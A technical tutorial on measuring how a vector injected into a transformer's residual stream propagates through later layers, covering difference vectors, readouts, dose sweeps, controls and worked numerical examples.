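# Measuring how a change to the residual stream propagates through a transformer's layers

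## The residual stream and what it means to follow a change through it

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes the sequence through a stack of layers, usually several dozen, to predict the next token. For each position in the sequence, the network keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which is a few thousand numbers long in a mid-sized model. Every layer reads this list and adds something to it. Layers pass information forward mainly through the residual stream, so researchers can change it at one layer and observe what happens to the change in later layers. The change may stay the same, grow, turn into something else, spread to other positions or vanish.

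One reason to measure this is activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its residual stream while it runs. The effect depends heavily on the layer. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports adding the same direction at the same strength at layers 8, 14, 16 and 24 of a 28-layer model. The target trait appeared in 1, 4, 6 and 225 of 300 trials, respectively. Other researchers want to know whether a direction that correlates with a concept plays any part in the computation. Others trace reasoning that a model never writes down. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, readings from the middle layers of Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 showed that the model had detected a bug in code it had only been asked to read.

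### How a layer changes the stream

Write h(m, t) for the residual stream at position t after layer m. At the bottom of the network, h(0, t) encodes little more than which token stands at t. Each layer then adds two vectors, one from an attention block and one from a multi-layer perceptron (MLP):

h(m, t) = h(m−1, t) + attention output + MLP output

Attention moves information between positions. Each attention block contains several heads. For position t, each head computes weights over t and the positions before it, takes a weighted average of vectors derived from the streams at those positions, and adds the result to the stream at t. The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number (the simplest replaces negative numbers with zero), and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

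In most current models, a normalisation step rescales the stream to a standard size before each block processes it. A block therefore responds to the stream's direction and hardly at all to its length, so an added vector of fixed length has less effect where the stream is longer. The stream gets longer with depth, and *Angular Steering* (2025) found this growth to be exponential in every model it tested.

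After the last layer, L, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix with one row per token in the vocabulary. Each token's score, or logit, is the inner product of its row with the normalised stream (the sum of the products of their matching entries). The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

Individual numbers in the stream have no special meaning. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, pointed out that rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would not change the model's behaviour. So researchers look for concepts in directions. Under the linear representation hypothesis, adding more of a direction φ strengthens a concept in the model's behaviour, and the inner product φ·h measures how strongly the concept is present. Barez,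 Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, judge the hypothesis a useful approximation with known counterexamples. Even where it holds, a concept's direction may differ between layers. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that each layer may store a concept along whatever direction works for the next steps, and that only the last layers have to match the unembedding.

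### The paired run and the difference vector

The measurement starts from two runs of the same prompt. The experimenter leaves the first run alone. In the second, the experimenter adds a vector v to the stream at one source layer l and one source position s, at a size and with controls that need a choice of their own:

h′(l, s) = h(l, s) + v

The weights and the tokens stay the same. At a later reading layer m, the difference vector is the altered stream minus the unaltered one:

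D(m, t) = h′(m, t) − h(m, t)

At the source, D equals v. It is tempting to expect D to remain v from there on, since layers only ever add to the stream. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel in which information, once added, persists unless a later layer deletes it. Summing all the additions between l and m makes the statement exact:

D(m, s) = v + the changes in the outputs of every attention and MLP block from layer l+1 to layer m

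The first term, v, never decays, but every block after the source layer reads an altered stream and so adds an altered output, and these changes can outweigh v or cancel it. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short technical note, uses this point to warn against inferring too much from the additive design. Because of the MLP's nonlinear function, the normalisation and attention's reading from other positions, the later stream equals neither the old stream plus v nor the old stream plus some simple function of v. The note accepts that additive edits often work, but argues that the architecture does not guarantee it, so each method has to be judged by its results. This account is closer to that of Elhage and colleagues than it looks. They worked with models of at most two layers and no MLPs, but still reported hints from other models of heads and neurons that seemed to erase what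 earlier layers had written.

Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers and is (1, 0) at the source layer. A later block subtracts half of the first number from itself and adds to the second number any amount by which the first exceeds 1.5. The unaltered run ends at (0.5, 0). If we inject v = (1, 0), the stream becomes (2, 0), the block adds (−1, 0.5), and the run ends at (1, 0.5). The difference between the two runs is D = (0.5, 0.5), so half of the injected component remains and the block has added a new component at right angles to it. Subtracting v instead gives D = (−0.5, 0), which is not the negative of the first difference.

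At other positions the first term is missing, so D consists entirely of changed block outputs. Attention has to start these changes, either because a head copies part of the altered vector forward or because the alteration shifts the attention weights, and both can happen at once. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, showed the shift in attention weights in Llama 3.1 8B. They listed five sentences, injected a concept vector into the tokens of one of them at layer 2, and asked the model which sentence it was. At layer 3, in every trial, all 32 heads increased their attention from the final token most strongly towards the right sentence. The answer took more layers to form. When the researchers decoded the final token's stream layer by layer, the correct sentence ranked first in 28% of trials at layer 4, 60% by layer 12 and 72% by layer 20, compared with 20%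 for guessing.

### Size, direction, meaning and effect

Four questions about D are easy to confuse, but answering one seldom answers another: how large D is, which direction it points, what it represents, and whether it changes the output.

The size of the change is the length of D, and dividing it by the length of v gives the gain. In *Chaos in reason* (2026), a perturbation around a single token grew quickly over the first few layers, held steady through the middle of the network and shrank again near the end. Raw lengths and projections (inner products with a fixed direction) are misleading when the stream itself is growing. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, the mean projection onto a trait direction rises from 0.23 at layer 1 to 156.2 at layer 27. Relative to the stream's length, it was 0.19 at layer 8 and 0.42 at layers 16 and 24, so most of the later rise came from the stream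 getting longer.

The usual measure of whether two vectors point in the same direction is their cosine, which is 1 when they do and 0 when they are at right angles. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained steering vectors to improve mathematical reasoning and then followed the resulting differences through the layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. One layer later, the difference at each token had a cosine of at least 0.8 with the average difference. The cosine fell in deeper layers but stayed above 0.3. But the differences were nearly at right angles to the steering vectors trained separately at those later layers, so an early vector did not turn into the one that would be learned at a later layer.

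Hahami and colleagues projected D onto the injected vector v, saw the projection fall exponentially with depth, and concluded that the network actively damps perturbations. It may well do so, but the projection would fall in the same way if D kept its full length and rotated away from v. They also took a rising cosine between the altered and unaltered streams as a sign of recovery, but the cosine would also return towards 1 if D stayed constant while the stream grew around it. Both measurements therefore need to be reported with the length of D.

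D can be studied in terms of the information it represents. Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues (2026) studied diffusion language models, which write by filling in masked tokens over several rounds, in *Subliminal Clocks*. They trained a small network at each layer to estimate from the stream how much of the text was already filled in, then shifted that signal at layer 6. The estimates had returned almost to their unaltered values by the final blocks, except when the shift was extreme. This is good evidence that later layers recompute the signal, but D itself may not have disappeared, because part of it could survive in directions the estimators don't respond to.

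A change's effect on the output is separate from all of these. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) compared halving the stream along thousands of dimensions with scrambling it along about four. The two edits changed the next-token probabilities almost equally, by 0.047 and 0.052 nats of KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Vectors of equal length can also have very different effects. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, steered Llama-3.1-8B towards translating English into Spanish. Their vector produced 82% of the effect of a reference intervention that replaced the stream at every later layer, while four other vectors of the same length produced between −32% and 8%.

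The presence of information also doesn't imply that the model uses it. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) examined 25 prompts on which a model suppressed a correct answer that was detectable inside it. Removing the direction used by a trained classifier restored none of the correct answers, while removing the direction of the competing false answer restored 11. The comparison is a little uneven because only the second removal has an obvious way to help.

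Shih and colleagues tested more strictly whether a model uses a change to the residual stream. They trained models to track a state through a series of moves, then flipped one hidden bit of the state in the residual stream without changing the visible text. The models treated the edit as a change of state, applying the next move to the flipped state in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for comparable edits in random directions.

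The same researchers also tested which part of D produces the effect of ordinary steering. They added a vector at one layer and subtracted it at a later one, which leaves only the changed block outputs. In all fourteen cases, the task-specific effect vanished unless they subtracted the vector late in the network, no earlier than block 18 in one model and block 22 in the other. So the copy of v carried in the stream still mattered many layers after the injection. However, the formula for D shows that if later blocks have already cancelled half of v, subtracting all of it leaves minus half of v behind, and that remainder could cause some of the loss.

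### One form for the readouts

To follow D through dozens of layers, one needs to reduce it to a few numbers. Most methods take an inner product with some chosen vector w:

readout = w·D

If w has length 1, the result is the amount of D that lies along w. In the two-number example, w = (1, 0) gives 0.5. For a token whose unembedding row is (1, −1), the result is 0, so, ignoring normalisation, the change doesn't affect that token's score even though it is present in the stream.

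Two of the standard choices of w use derivatives. A derivative is the rate at which one number changes when another changes by a tiny amount. A Jacobian is the table of all such rates between two vectors. Here, J(l→m) is the Jacobian between the stream at one layer and position and the stream at a later layer. For a small enough v, D is close to J(l→m) v, the injected vector multiplied by that table. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) stresses that this holds only near the point where the derivatives are taken. It fails in the example above, where the actual difference was (0.5, 0.5). The Jacobian at the unaltered stream predicts (0.5, 0), because a tiny push does not cross the threshold of 1.5.

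| Choice of w at layer m | Where it comes from | What w·D measures |
|---|---|---|
| v, scaled to length 1 | the injected vector itself | how much of the change still lies along the original direction |
| J(l→m) v, scaled to length 1 | the injected vector, transported by the Jacobian | how much of the change lies where a small push along v would have ended up |
| J(m→L)ᵀ u | the unembedding row u of one token, pulled back from the last layer | roughly how far the change will move that token's score |
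| a probe's weights | a linear classifier trained on labelled examples at layer m | how far the change moves the classifier's score for the labelled property |

Hahami and colleagues used the first. In the third, the superscript T means that the Jacobian's rows and columns are swapped. Carrying D forward to the last layer and scoring it against u gives the same number as carrying u back to layer m and scoring it against D. Carrying u back needs only one calculation per token, however many differences one wants to read. Using u directly, without the Jacobian, gives the logit lens. A probe's weights can be used both to inject a change and to read its effect. *RAPTOR* (2026), for example, trains probes to obtain a vector to inject.

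The form is exact for a linear probe, whose constant offset is the same in both runs and cancels in the subtraction. It fails for the nonlinear estimators of Rulli and colleagues, which must be applied to the full stream from each run. It is approximate for the logit lens because the final normalisation divides the altered and unaltered streams by different amounts, so a token's score can change even when u·D is zero.

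## Introducing the change and recording the raw difference

Before running the pair, the experimenter must choose the direction of v, the source layer, the positions and the size of the change. Any of these choices can alter the result, sometimes enough to reverse it.

### Choosing the direction

Most experiments use a concept vector. The experimenter writes two sets of prompts that differ in one respect, runs the unaltered model on both, and subtracts one average from the other at the source layer:

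v = mean of h(l) over prompts with the concept − mean of h(l) over prompts without it

*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) built a gender direction this way from at least 30 matched pairs such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". *One Model, Many Minds* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) built vectors for roles such as mathematician and doctor by contrasting questions that followed a role description with plain questions.

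An average can hide disagreement among the prompts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) checks for this by taking the cosine between each pair's difference and the averaged vector, then averaging those cosines. If the result is low, no single direction describes the contrast well. Pairing the prompts differently changes the result of this check but not the averaged vector, so the pairs have to match in everything except the concept.

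A concept vector is also specific to the layer it was taken from. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) found that a concept's vectors at distant layers were mostly nearly orthogonal, although one exception kept a cosine of 0.4 to 0.5 across 14 to 16 layers. The paper compares two concepts by computing their cosine at each layer and averaging the results, because averaging each concept's vectors over layers first would blend nearly unrelated directions. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) instead compares vectors from different layers directly, on the grounds that an additive stream gives all layers one shared space. It found cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 between some vectors taken from layers 12 to 41 of one model, so some directions persist. But a low cosine would be hard to interpret, because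 either the concepts could differ or the encoding could have rotated between the layers.

Directions can also come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to reconstruct each stream vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. Another method, MELBO, searches for the direction that changes a later layer most. A large gain along such a direction doesn't show that the network amplifies perturbations in general, because the search selected for a large gain.

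*Finding features in transformers*, a March 2026 post, compared concept vectors, SAE directions and random directions in three models. The concept vectors represented shifts such as English to Mandarin and Python to Haskell. At the same size, they produced a much stronger response than the SAE and random directions, which needed much larger changes to match it. A gain measured along one kind of direction therefore shouldn't be quoted for another.

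### Choosing the layer and the positions

Researchers disagree about the best source layer. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tried to steer answers from London to Paris. In the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B, adding a concept vector at layer 22 led the model to place Big Ben in "the heart of Paris, France", while adding one at layer 13 had no effect. By contrast, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, trained fixed vectors to reproduce the gains from reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and coding, and found that the vectors worked well at low and middle layers but poorly near the output.

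The difference probably comes from the tasks. Billa's vector only has to make one answer more likely, and a late vector can do that almost directly through the unembedding. A reasoning vector has to affect different tokens in different ways, which takes further layers. Cai and colleagues tested something close to this by varying the strength of the late vectors from token to token, which improved performance at all four late layers tested.

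Measuring how a change propagates requires layers after the one where it is introduced. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim introduce the change at layer 2 by default and measure its effect at the second-to-last layer, because the last layer behaves atypically. Layer numbers should be reported with the model's depth because, as *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* points out, layer 24 is 86% of the way through Qwen2.5-7B but 71% of the way through Ministral-3-8B.

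Adding v at a single position makes the result easier to interpret, because adding it at every position makes each D a mix of the local copy of v and whatever attention brought from other positions. Adding v at more positions also doesn't guarantee more of the desired effect. Zeng and colleagues found that steering one prompt token did better on answer accuracy than steering all the prompt tokens or all the response tokens, and that the final prompt token worked best.

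When the runs generate text, the altered run may produce a different token than the original. D at later positions then reflects the difference in text as well as the change to the residual stream. The simplest solution is to feed both runs the same fixed text.

### Setting the size relative to the stream

Because of normalisation, the length of v matters only relative to the length of h. The effect of v also depends on its direction relative to h. Suppose h = (3, 4), which has length 5, and the normalisation divides by length, so the next block receives (0.6, 0.8). Adding (0.3, 0.4) gives (3.3, 4.4), which also normalises to (0.6, 0.8), so the block's input is unchanged. Adding (−0.4, 0.3), a vector of the same length, gives (2.6, 4.3), which normalises to about (0.52, 0.86), a change of about (−0.08, 0.06).

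The first addition has a small delayed effect. The next block adds the same output as before, but to a longer residual stream vector, so it changes the vector's direction slightly less. The block after that therefore receives a different input.

If h were (30, 40), adding (−0.4, 0.3) would change the block's input by only about (−0.008, 0.006). A fixed change likewise has less effect on the block's input in later layers, where the stream's norm is larger. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, a 2023 post, measured growth of about 4.5% per layer in GPT2-XL between layers 5 and 41, which compounds to nearly a factor of five. Such growth is common, but in some EleutherAI models the norm shrank over part of the network, and the norm at the special token that opens a text followed an irregular curve.

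The post's favoured explanation is that normalisation makes old content hard to erase. To cancel a vector exactly, a block would need information about the stream's norm, which normalisation removes from the block's input. Writing new content slightly larger than the old is easier, and over many layers the new content outweighs the old. Part of this account is supported by the post's finding that the weights of GPT2-XL themselves produce larger outputs in later layers. The explanation for why training would produce such weights remains a conjecture.

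The usual remedy is to choose a fraction α and scale the vector to that fraction of the stream's length. Writing ‖x‖ for the length of a vector x, Zeng and colleagues use

h′ = h + α (‖h‖ / ‖v‖) v

With α = 0.1, the injected vector is a tenth as long as the residual stream vector at the token and layer where it is added. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026), a study of a speech model, instead scales the injected vector by the stream's median length at each layer, so that α "means the same thing at every depth". But its published code also multiplies the vector by 1 − layer/31. At α = 0.30, the injected vector therefore falls to about 15% of the median length halfway up and to zero at layer 31. Reporting the actual ratio ‖v‖/‖h‖ avoids this confusion.

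Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotate the stream instead of adding to it:

h′ = cos θ · h + sin θ · ‖h‖ · d

Here d is a unit vector along the part of the chosen direction perpendicular to h. The rotation leaves the stream's length unchanged, so none of the perturbation goes into a change in length that normalisation would remove. The angle θ measures the size of the perturbation. Their main result also held when they used plain addition.

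### What to record

At each later layer, the experimenter stores both streams, subtracts, and computes four numbers. A fifth comes from the output.

| Measure | Formula | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the difference | ‖D‖ | whether the stream grew too |
| Relative length | ‖D‖ / ‖h‖ | where D points |
| Angle to the injected vector | arccos of D·v / (‖D‖ ‖v‖) | how large D is, and what it has turned into |
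| Angle between clean and altered states | arccos of h·h′ / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖) | any part of D that lies along h |
| KL divergence of the output | Σ p log(p/q) | which tokens became likelier |

The two-number network from the previous section shows why one of these measures isn't enough. There v was (1, 0), the unaltered run ended at (0.5, 0), and D was (0.5, 0.5). D has length 0.71, so the change has shrunk and the gain is below 1. But its relative length has risen from 1 to 1.41, because the stream shrank more. D lies 45° from v, and the altered state lies about 27° from the unaltered one.

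When D is short, its cosine with v should be compared with what chance would produce. In d dimensions, the cosine between two random directions averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√d, which *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* puts at 0.016 to 0.020 for the models it studied. A cosine of 0.05 is therefore unlikely to be chance, but it means that only 0.25% of D's squared length lies along v.

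KL divergence compares the next-token probabilities of the two runs. If p is a token's probability in the unaltered run and q its probability in the altered one, the measure sums p log(p/q) over the vocabulary. It is zero when the distributions match. Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens and the injection moves their probabilities from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is then 0.8 log(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.4), or about 0.09 nats with natural logarithms. Swapping the runs gives about 0.10, so researchers should state which run supplied p.

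The divergence can also measure side effects. Billa divides the rise in the target answer's probability by the KL divergence on 50 unrelated prompts. For arithmetic prompts in Gemma-2-2B, this ratio was 0.84 at the layer Billa's method recommends and 0.094 at the middle layer.

Zeng and colleagues injected trained vectors at the final prompt token in the middle layer and measured the angle between the clean and altered states. The average angle rose from about 12° at that layer to over 40° at the last layer. If the two states have the same length, an angle θ implies a relative difference of 2 sin(θ/2), so the difference grew from roughly 21% of the stream's length to 68%. They conclude that the network amplifies the perturbation, and it did relative to the stream. But the angle doesn't show whether D still pointed along the injected vector. These vectors were also trained for their effect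 on the model's answers, so other vectors of the same size might not grow as much.

Comparing D with another difference vector, or with some other fixed direction, is often more informative than comparing it with v. Sinii and colleagues found that their steering vectors for mathematical reasoning drifted as they passed through Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They also compared the average differences that reached the final layer from different source layers. For every source layer except the last, these had cosines of at least 0.75 with one another. *Steering Awareness* (2025) followed 18 injected concepts from layer 28 to layer 41 and measured the angle between each difference and a direction associated with detecting the injection. Alignment with this direction rose at every layer and varied little between concepts. In both cases the differences moved closer to a common direction, which the angle to v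 alone would not have shown.

A single number can also summarise how sensitive the rest of the network is to a change at a given layer. Billa averages the effect of small random perturbations on the output:

λ(l) = (1/K) Σₖ ‖f(h + αεₖ) − f(h)‖ / α, with α = 0.01 ‖h‖ and K = 10

Here each εₖ is a random direction of length 1, f maps the residual stream at layer l to the logits, and α is the absolute length of the step, set to 1% of the stream's length. λ is therefore the gain measured at the output, averaged over ten random directions. On arithmetic prompts in Gemma-2-2B, λ fell from 1,038 at layer 18 to 415 at layer 24, then rose to 1,469 at layer 25, the last layer.

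Billa takes a high λ as a sign that steering will have unpredictable effects, and layers with higher λ did respond less well to steering (a rank correlation of −0.71 across five kinds of prompt). But λ divides by the absolute length of the change, so it tends to fall as the residual stream vector h gets longer, even if a 1% step has the same effect at every layer. Steering also worked better in later layers in these experiments, so depth alone could produce much of the correlation. Multiplying λ by ‖h‖ would give the effect per relative step and make layers easier to compare.

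### Plateaus: when small changes do almost nothing

The formula for λ uses one step size, as do many steering experiments. Work since 2024 suggests that relying on a single size is risky, because the response to a perturbation can stay nearly flat over a wide range of sizes and then rise suddenly.

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, drew on a theory about how networks store information. If a network represents more concepts than its stream has dimensions, their directions must overlap, so each active concept interferes slightly with others. A network that computes with such concepts would need to suppress small amounts of interference. To test for this, they rotated the stream near the start of GPT2-small towards random directions and measured the KL divergence at the output. The divergence barely changed until the angle reached about 40°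 when they started from states produced by real text, but it rose immediately when they started from random vectors.

The comparison with random starting points is essential because, in any smooth network, KL divergence grows with the square of a small perturbation, so its curve starts flat whether or not the network suppresses the perturbation. The distance between late-layer states doesn't have this built-in flatness, and it also shows plateaus.

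Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) used that distance in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*. They took the streams A and B that two prompts produced after the first layer, replaced the first prompt's stream with A + α(B − A), and increased α from 0 to 1 in 50 steps. For dissimilar prompts, the final state stayed close to where it began, jumped partway through, then stayed close to its end point. For similar prompts, such as two sentences ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the final state changed almost evenly. The jump was sharper in larger models and grew sharper with training, while in untrained models the change was nearly linear. They concluded that the stream contains large stable regions within which the output hardly changes. They saw similar results in several other model families, but Gemma was an exception.

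Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) later narrowed the claim in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*. They built artificial stream vectors from SAE directions and found that these lacked the plateaus around real ones. *Activation plateaus*, an October 2025 post, describes the plateau as a nonlinearity that the network has learned and points out that it raises questions for the linear representation hypothesis. If a concept were just a matter of degree along a direction, we would expect a more gradual response.

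Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim returned to the theory in June 2026 with a stricter test. For each direction, they measured the plateau-breaking angle, which is the smallest rotation towards that direction at which the later difference crosses a threshold. They then did the same for mixtures of two directions. If the network responds only to the overall size of a perturbation, an even mixture should break the plateau at the same angle as either direction alone, after adjusting for how sensitive the network is to each. If it responds to each concept separately, the mixture should need a larger angle, because only part of it lies along each concept. They summarize the result with an exponent p, which is 2 in the first case and larger in the second.

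Pairs of concept vectors gave an average p of 2.42 in Gemma-2-9B, while random directions gave 2.03. The concept vectors also stayed above 2 in five other models. The effect is consistent but modest. By their formula, a p of 2.3, close to the median for concept vectors, means that an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions has to go only about 5% further. They also acknowledge that plateaus could reflect general robustness acquired in training, or a mechanism that pulls unusual states back towards ordinary ones. Under either explanation, the difference between concept vectors and random directions would remain.

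For the measurement, the plateau's existence matters more than its cause. On the same prompt and along the same direction, a perturbation well inside the plateau may produce a small difference in late layers, while one just beyond its edge may produce a large one. A prediction based on very small changes, as in the Jacobian methods, may therefore not match the measured effect, so their agreement has to be checked separately.

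### One size is not enough

Behavioural measurements have the same problem. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) asked whether a steering vector tuned in ordinary chat works equally well when the model acts as an agent, calling tools over several turns. The usual summary is the effect in the agent setting divided by the effect in chat at the same multiple of the vector. A ratio above 1 suggests that the agent setting amplifies steering, and a ratio below 1 suggests that it weakens it.

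Pinto varied the dose in both settings. In all five cases where the ratio could be scored, it was above 1 at one dose and below 1 at another. For Llama-3.1-8B it ranged from 0.067 to 1.108, and in one of the OLMo-2-7B cases from 3.877 to 0.590. Whether a model counts as an amplifier or an attenuator therefore depends as much on the chosen dose as on the model.

The effect of steering typically follows an S-shaped curve, flat at low doses, steep in the middle and flat again at high ones. If two settings have the same maximum effect but the curve rises at a higher dose in one of them, the ratio of their effects will be far from 1 at a low dose and close to 1 at a high one. You can't tell from either ratio that the curve has shifted along the dose axis.

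Pinto replaces the ratio with a location on the dose axis. For each setting, a fitted curve gives the midpoint m, the dose at which the response is halfway between its lowest and highest levels:

response = lowest + (highest − lowest) / (1 + (m/dose)ᵏ)

where k sets the steepness. The result, dEC50, is the midpoint in the agent setting minus the midpoint in chat. In Llama-3.1-8B the midpoint rose from 4.8 to 5.9, so the agent needed a larger dose. In one case with Qwen2.5-7B it fell from 33.0 to 20.6. Yet at certain doses these two cases had almost the same ratio, 1.00 and 1.04. Because each model has its own dose units, comparisons between models need the ratio of midpoints instead. In Gemma-3-12B, for instance, the agent setting reached half its effect at 62% of the chat dose.

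The midpoint's value varied by up to a factor of three with the type of curve Pinto fitted, so the direction of the shift is more reliable than its size. The evidence that the shift can go upwards comes only from Llama, where the confidence interval includes zero under a stricter rule for excluding high doses. In another OLMo-2-7B case, which Pinto excluded, the agent's measured response fell from 0.995 at dose 30 to about zero at dose 43 because the text had stopped making sense. This collapse made the fitted curve show an upward shift of 20.4, even though the raw data crossed the halfway level 3.6 units earlier than in chat. A sweep should therefore record at every dose whether the output is still coherent.

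The same approach works for D. An experimenter can increase the size of the perturbation and report the size at which the relative difference, or the KL divergence, crosses a fixed threshold, instead of reporting the gain at one size. The plateau-breaking angle is a measure of this kind. Pinto requires at least five doses that span a factor of four and lie on both sides of the midpoint, which is also a reasonable minimum for a perturbation sweep.

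### Controls and checks

The most important control is a set of random directions with the same length as v, injected at the same layer and position. Without them, a large D may show only that the network is sensitive at that point. Pinto uses at least five in each case. How they are drawn also matters. In GPT2-small, Heimersheim and Mendel found that directions drawn evenly from the whole space had much less effect than directions that matched the mean and covariance of real streams, and so varied most where real streams do. Almost any concept vector therefore looks unusually effective when compared with evenly drawn directions.

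Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, identified a subtler problem with a common way to perturb a state h, which is to move it towards another state x, along x − h. That direction contains −h, so moving along it removes what the prompt had put into the stream as well as adding something new. On average, such directions change the output more than directions without −h. Lee and Heimersheim instead leave h out, for example by using the difference between two other states. Earlier work had suggested that SAE reconstruction errors have an abnormally large effect, but they did not when compared with this improved baseline. Heimersheim also lost confidence in one of the 2024 plateau results, that moving towards another real state breaks the plateau sooner than moving in a random direction.

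The strictest control so far comes from Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, who build a vector the same way as a concept vector but pair the prompts at random, so that it shares the statistics of real differences and lacks only the concept. In their mixture test it scored 2.05, about the same as a random direction. Matching the stream's statistics may still miss some relevant directions. Cai and colleagues found that their trained steering vectors lay mainly in directions along which the stream varies little, and covariance-matched vectors mostly lie outside those directions. It makes sense to use both matched controls and controls drawn evenly from all directions when the budget allows.

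Injecting v/2 tests whether the response is proportional. If it is, D halves and the KL divergence falls to about a quarter. In the two-number network, injecting v gives (0.5, 0.5), but injecting v/2 gives (0.25, 0) rather than (0.25, 0.25), so the response is not proportional. Injecting −v is another useful test, since a proportional response would only change sign.

Steps can also be too small for the computer's arithmetic. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which neighbouring values differ by about 0.4% to 0.8%. A step of 1% of the stream's length changes a typical entry by only a little more than that, so rounding can distort much of the injected vector before it reaches the next block. Running the pair in 32-bit arithmetic largely solves the problem. One easy check is to inject a zero vector, which should give a difference of zero; any remainder is numerical noise.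 Another is to subtract the streams at the source layer, which shows whether the vector that arrived is the one intended. The code for *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* processes altered and unaltered runs in the same batch, which also helps because a different batch size can change the rounding.

The norm of the residual stream needs checking whenever the prompts differ. Pinto found that it was 9% to 14% smaller in the agent setting than in chat, so the same dose was a relatively larger perturbation there. This should lower the midpoint in every model, but Llama's was higher, so the difference in norm can't be the whole explanation.

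Finally, the experiment needs more than one prompt. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim take the median over 30 short texts. Their two example concept vectors had a larger median effect than random directions at every angle, but at some angles this held for as few as 63% of prompts, so an experimenter using a single prompt could easily have found the opposite. The absolute size of the response also varied greatly between prompts, for both concept vectors and random directions. Comparing the two within each prompt before averaging removes most of this shared variation.

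## Identity readouts: assuming a direction keeps its meaning

Reading a change takes the least compute if we assume that directions keep their meaning across layers, so that a vector means the same thing at layer 20 as it did at layer 10. Researchers use this assumption in two ways.

One identity readout projects D onto the injected vector v, which gives v·D(m, s) / ‖v‖. If v has length 4 and the reading is 3, three quarters of the change appears to have survived.

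The other is the logit lens, which sends the stream at an intermediate layer straight to the vocabulary. If N is the final normalisation and U the unembedding, the lens gives each token the score it would get if the network stopped there:

lens(h) = U N(h)

In a paired run, the experimenter applies the lens to both streams and subtracts one set of scores from the other. Applying the lens to D alone would discard the size of the change, because the normalisation would scale a short D to the same length as a long one.

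*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) writes the model's true scores as U N(h + the outputs of all later blocks) and the logit lens as the same formula with those outputs set to zero. In terms of derivatives, the lens replaces J(m→L) with the identity matrix, which returns every vector unchanged. The projection makes the same replacement for the layers between the source and the reading layer. D is measured at layer m, but treating its component along v as what remains of the change assumes that J(l→m) is a scalar multiple of the identity.

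### Why the assumption is plausible

A transformer's skip connections carry the stream past each block unchanged, so a layer whose blocks add nothing is exactly the identity, which training can easily reach. Training also usually penalises large weights, which favours many small updates over a few large ones. A network could compute the same outputs while rotating its coordinates at every layer, but its blocks would have to keep cancelling the stream's contents and writing them back along new directions.

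*Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) gives some direct support for assuming that a direction keeps its meaning across layers. Adding an SAE direction from layer 28 of Gemma-2-9B at earlier layers steers the model about as strongly as adding it at layer 28. SAEs at neighbouring layers also contain directions with high cosine similarity to the layer-28 direction. Related features from more distant layers have less similar directions, and the paper suggests that they activate the layer-28 feature through more complex computation. So an early change can reach a later feature either by keeping its direction or through computation that changes it.

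Identity readouts also take very little compute. The projection takes one inner product per layer and position, and the logit lens takes one multiplication by a matrix the model already has. Neither needs training data or derivatives, so both are convenient for a first look at every layer.

### How a growing change can look reversed

Suppose each layer multiplies a small change by the matrix

[[0.9, −1.2], [1.2, 0.9]]

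This turns every vector by about 53° and makes it 1.5 times as long. Starting from v = (1, 0), the first layer gives (0.9, 1.2). The second gives (0.9 × 0.9 − 1.2 × 1.2, 1.2 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 1.2), or (−0.63, 2.16).

| Layers after the source | D | Length of D | Identity readout | Cosine with v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | (0.9, 1.2) | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 2 | (−0.63, 2.16) | 2.25 | −0.63 | −0.28 |

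The change more than doubled in length, but the readout suggests that the network weakened it slightly and then reversed it. The original v is still part of the change, but the blocks have added (−1.63, 2.16) to it. After seven layers the change has turned 372° in total, 12° past a full circle, so the readout of 16.7 is close to the true length of 17.1. An experimenter who read only that layer would think the identity assumption held almost perfectly.

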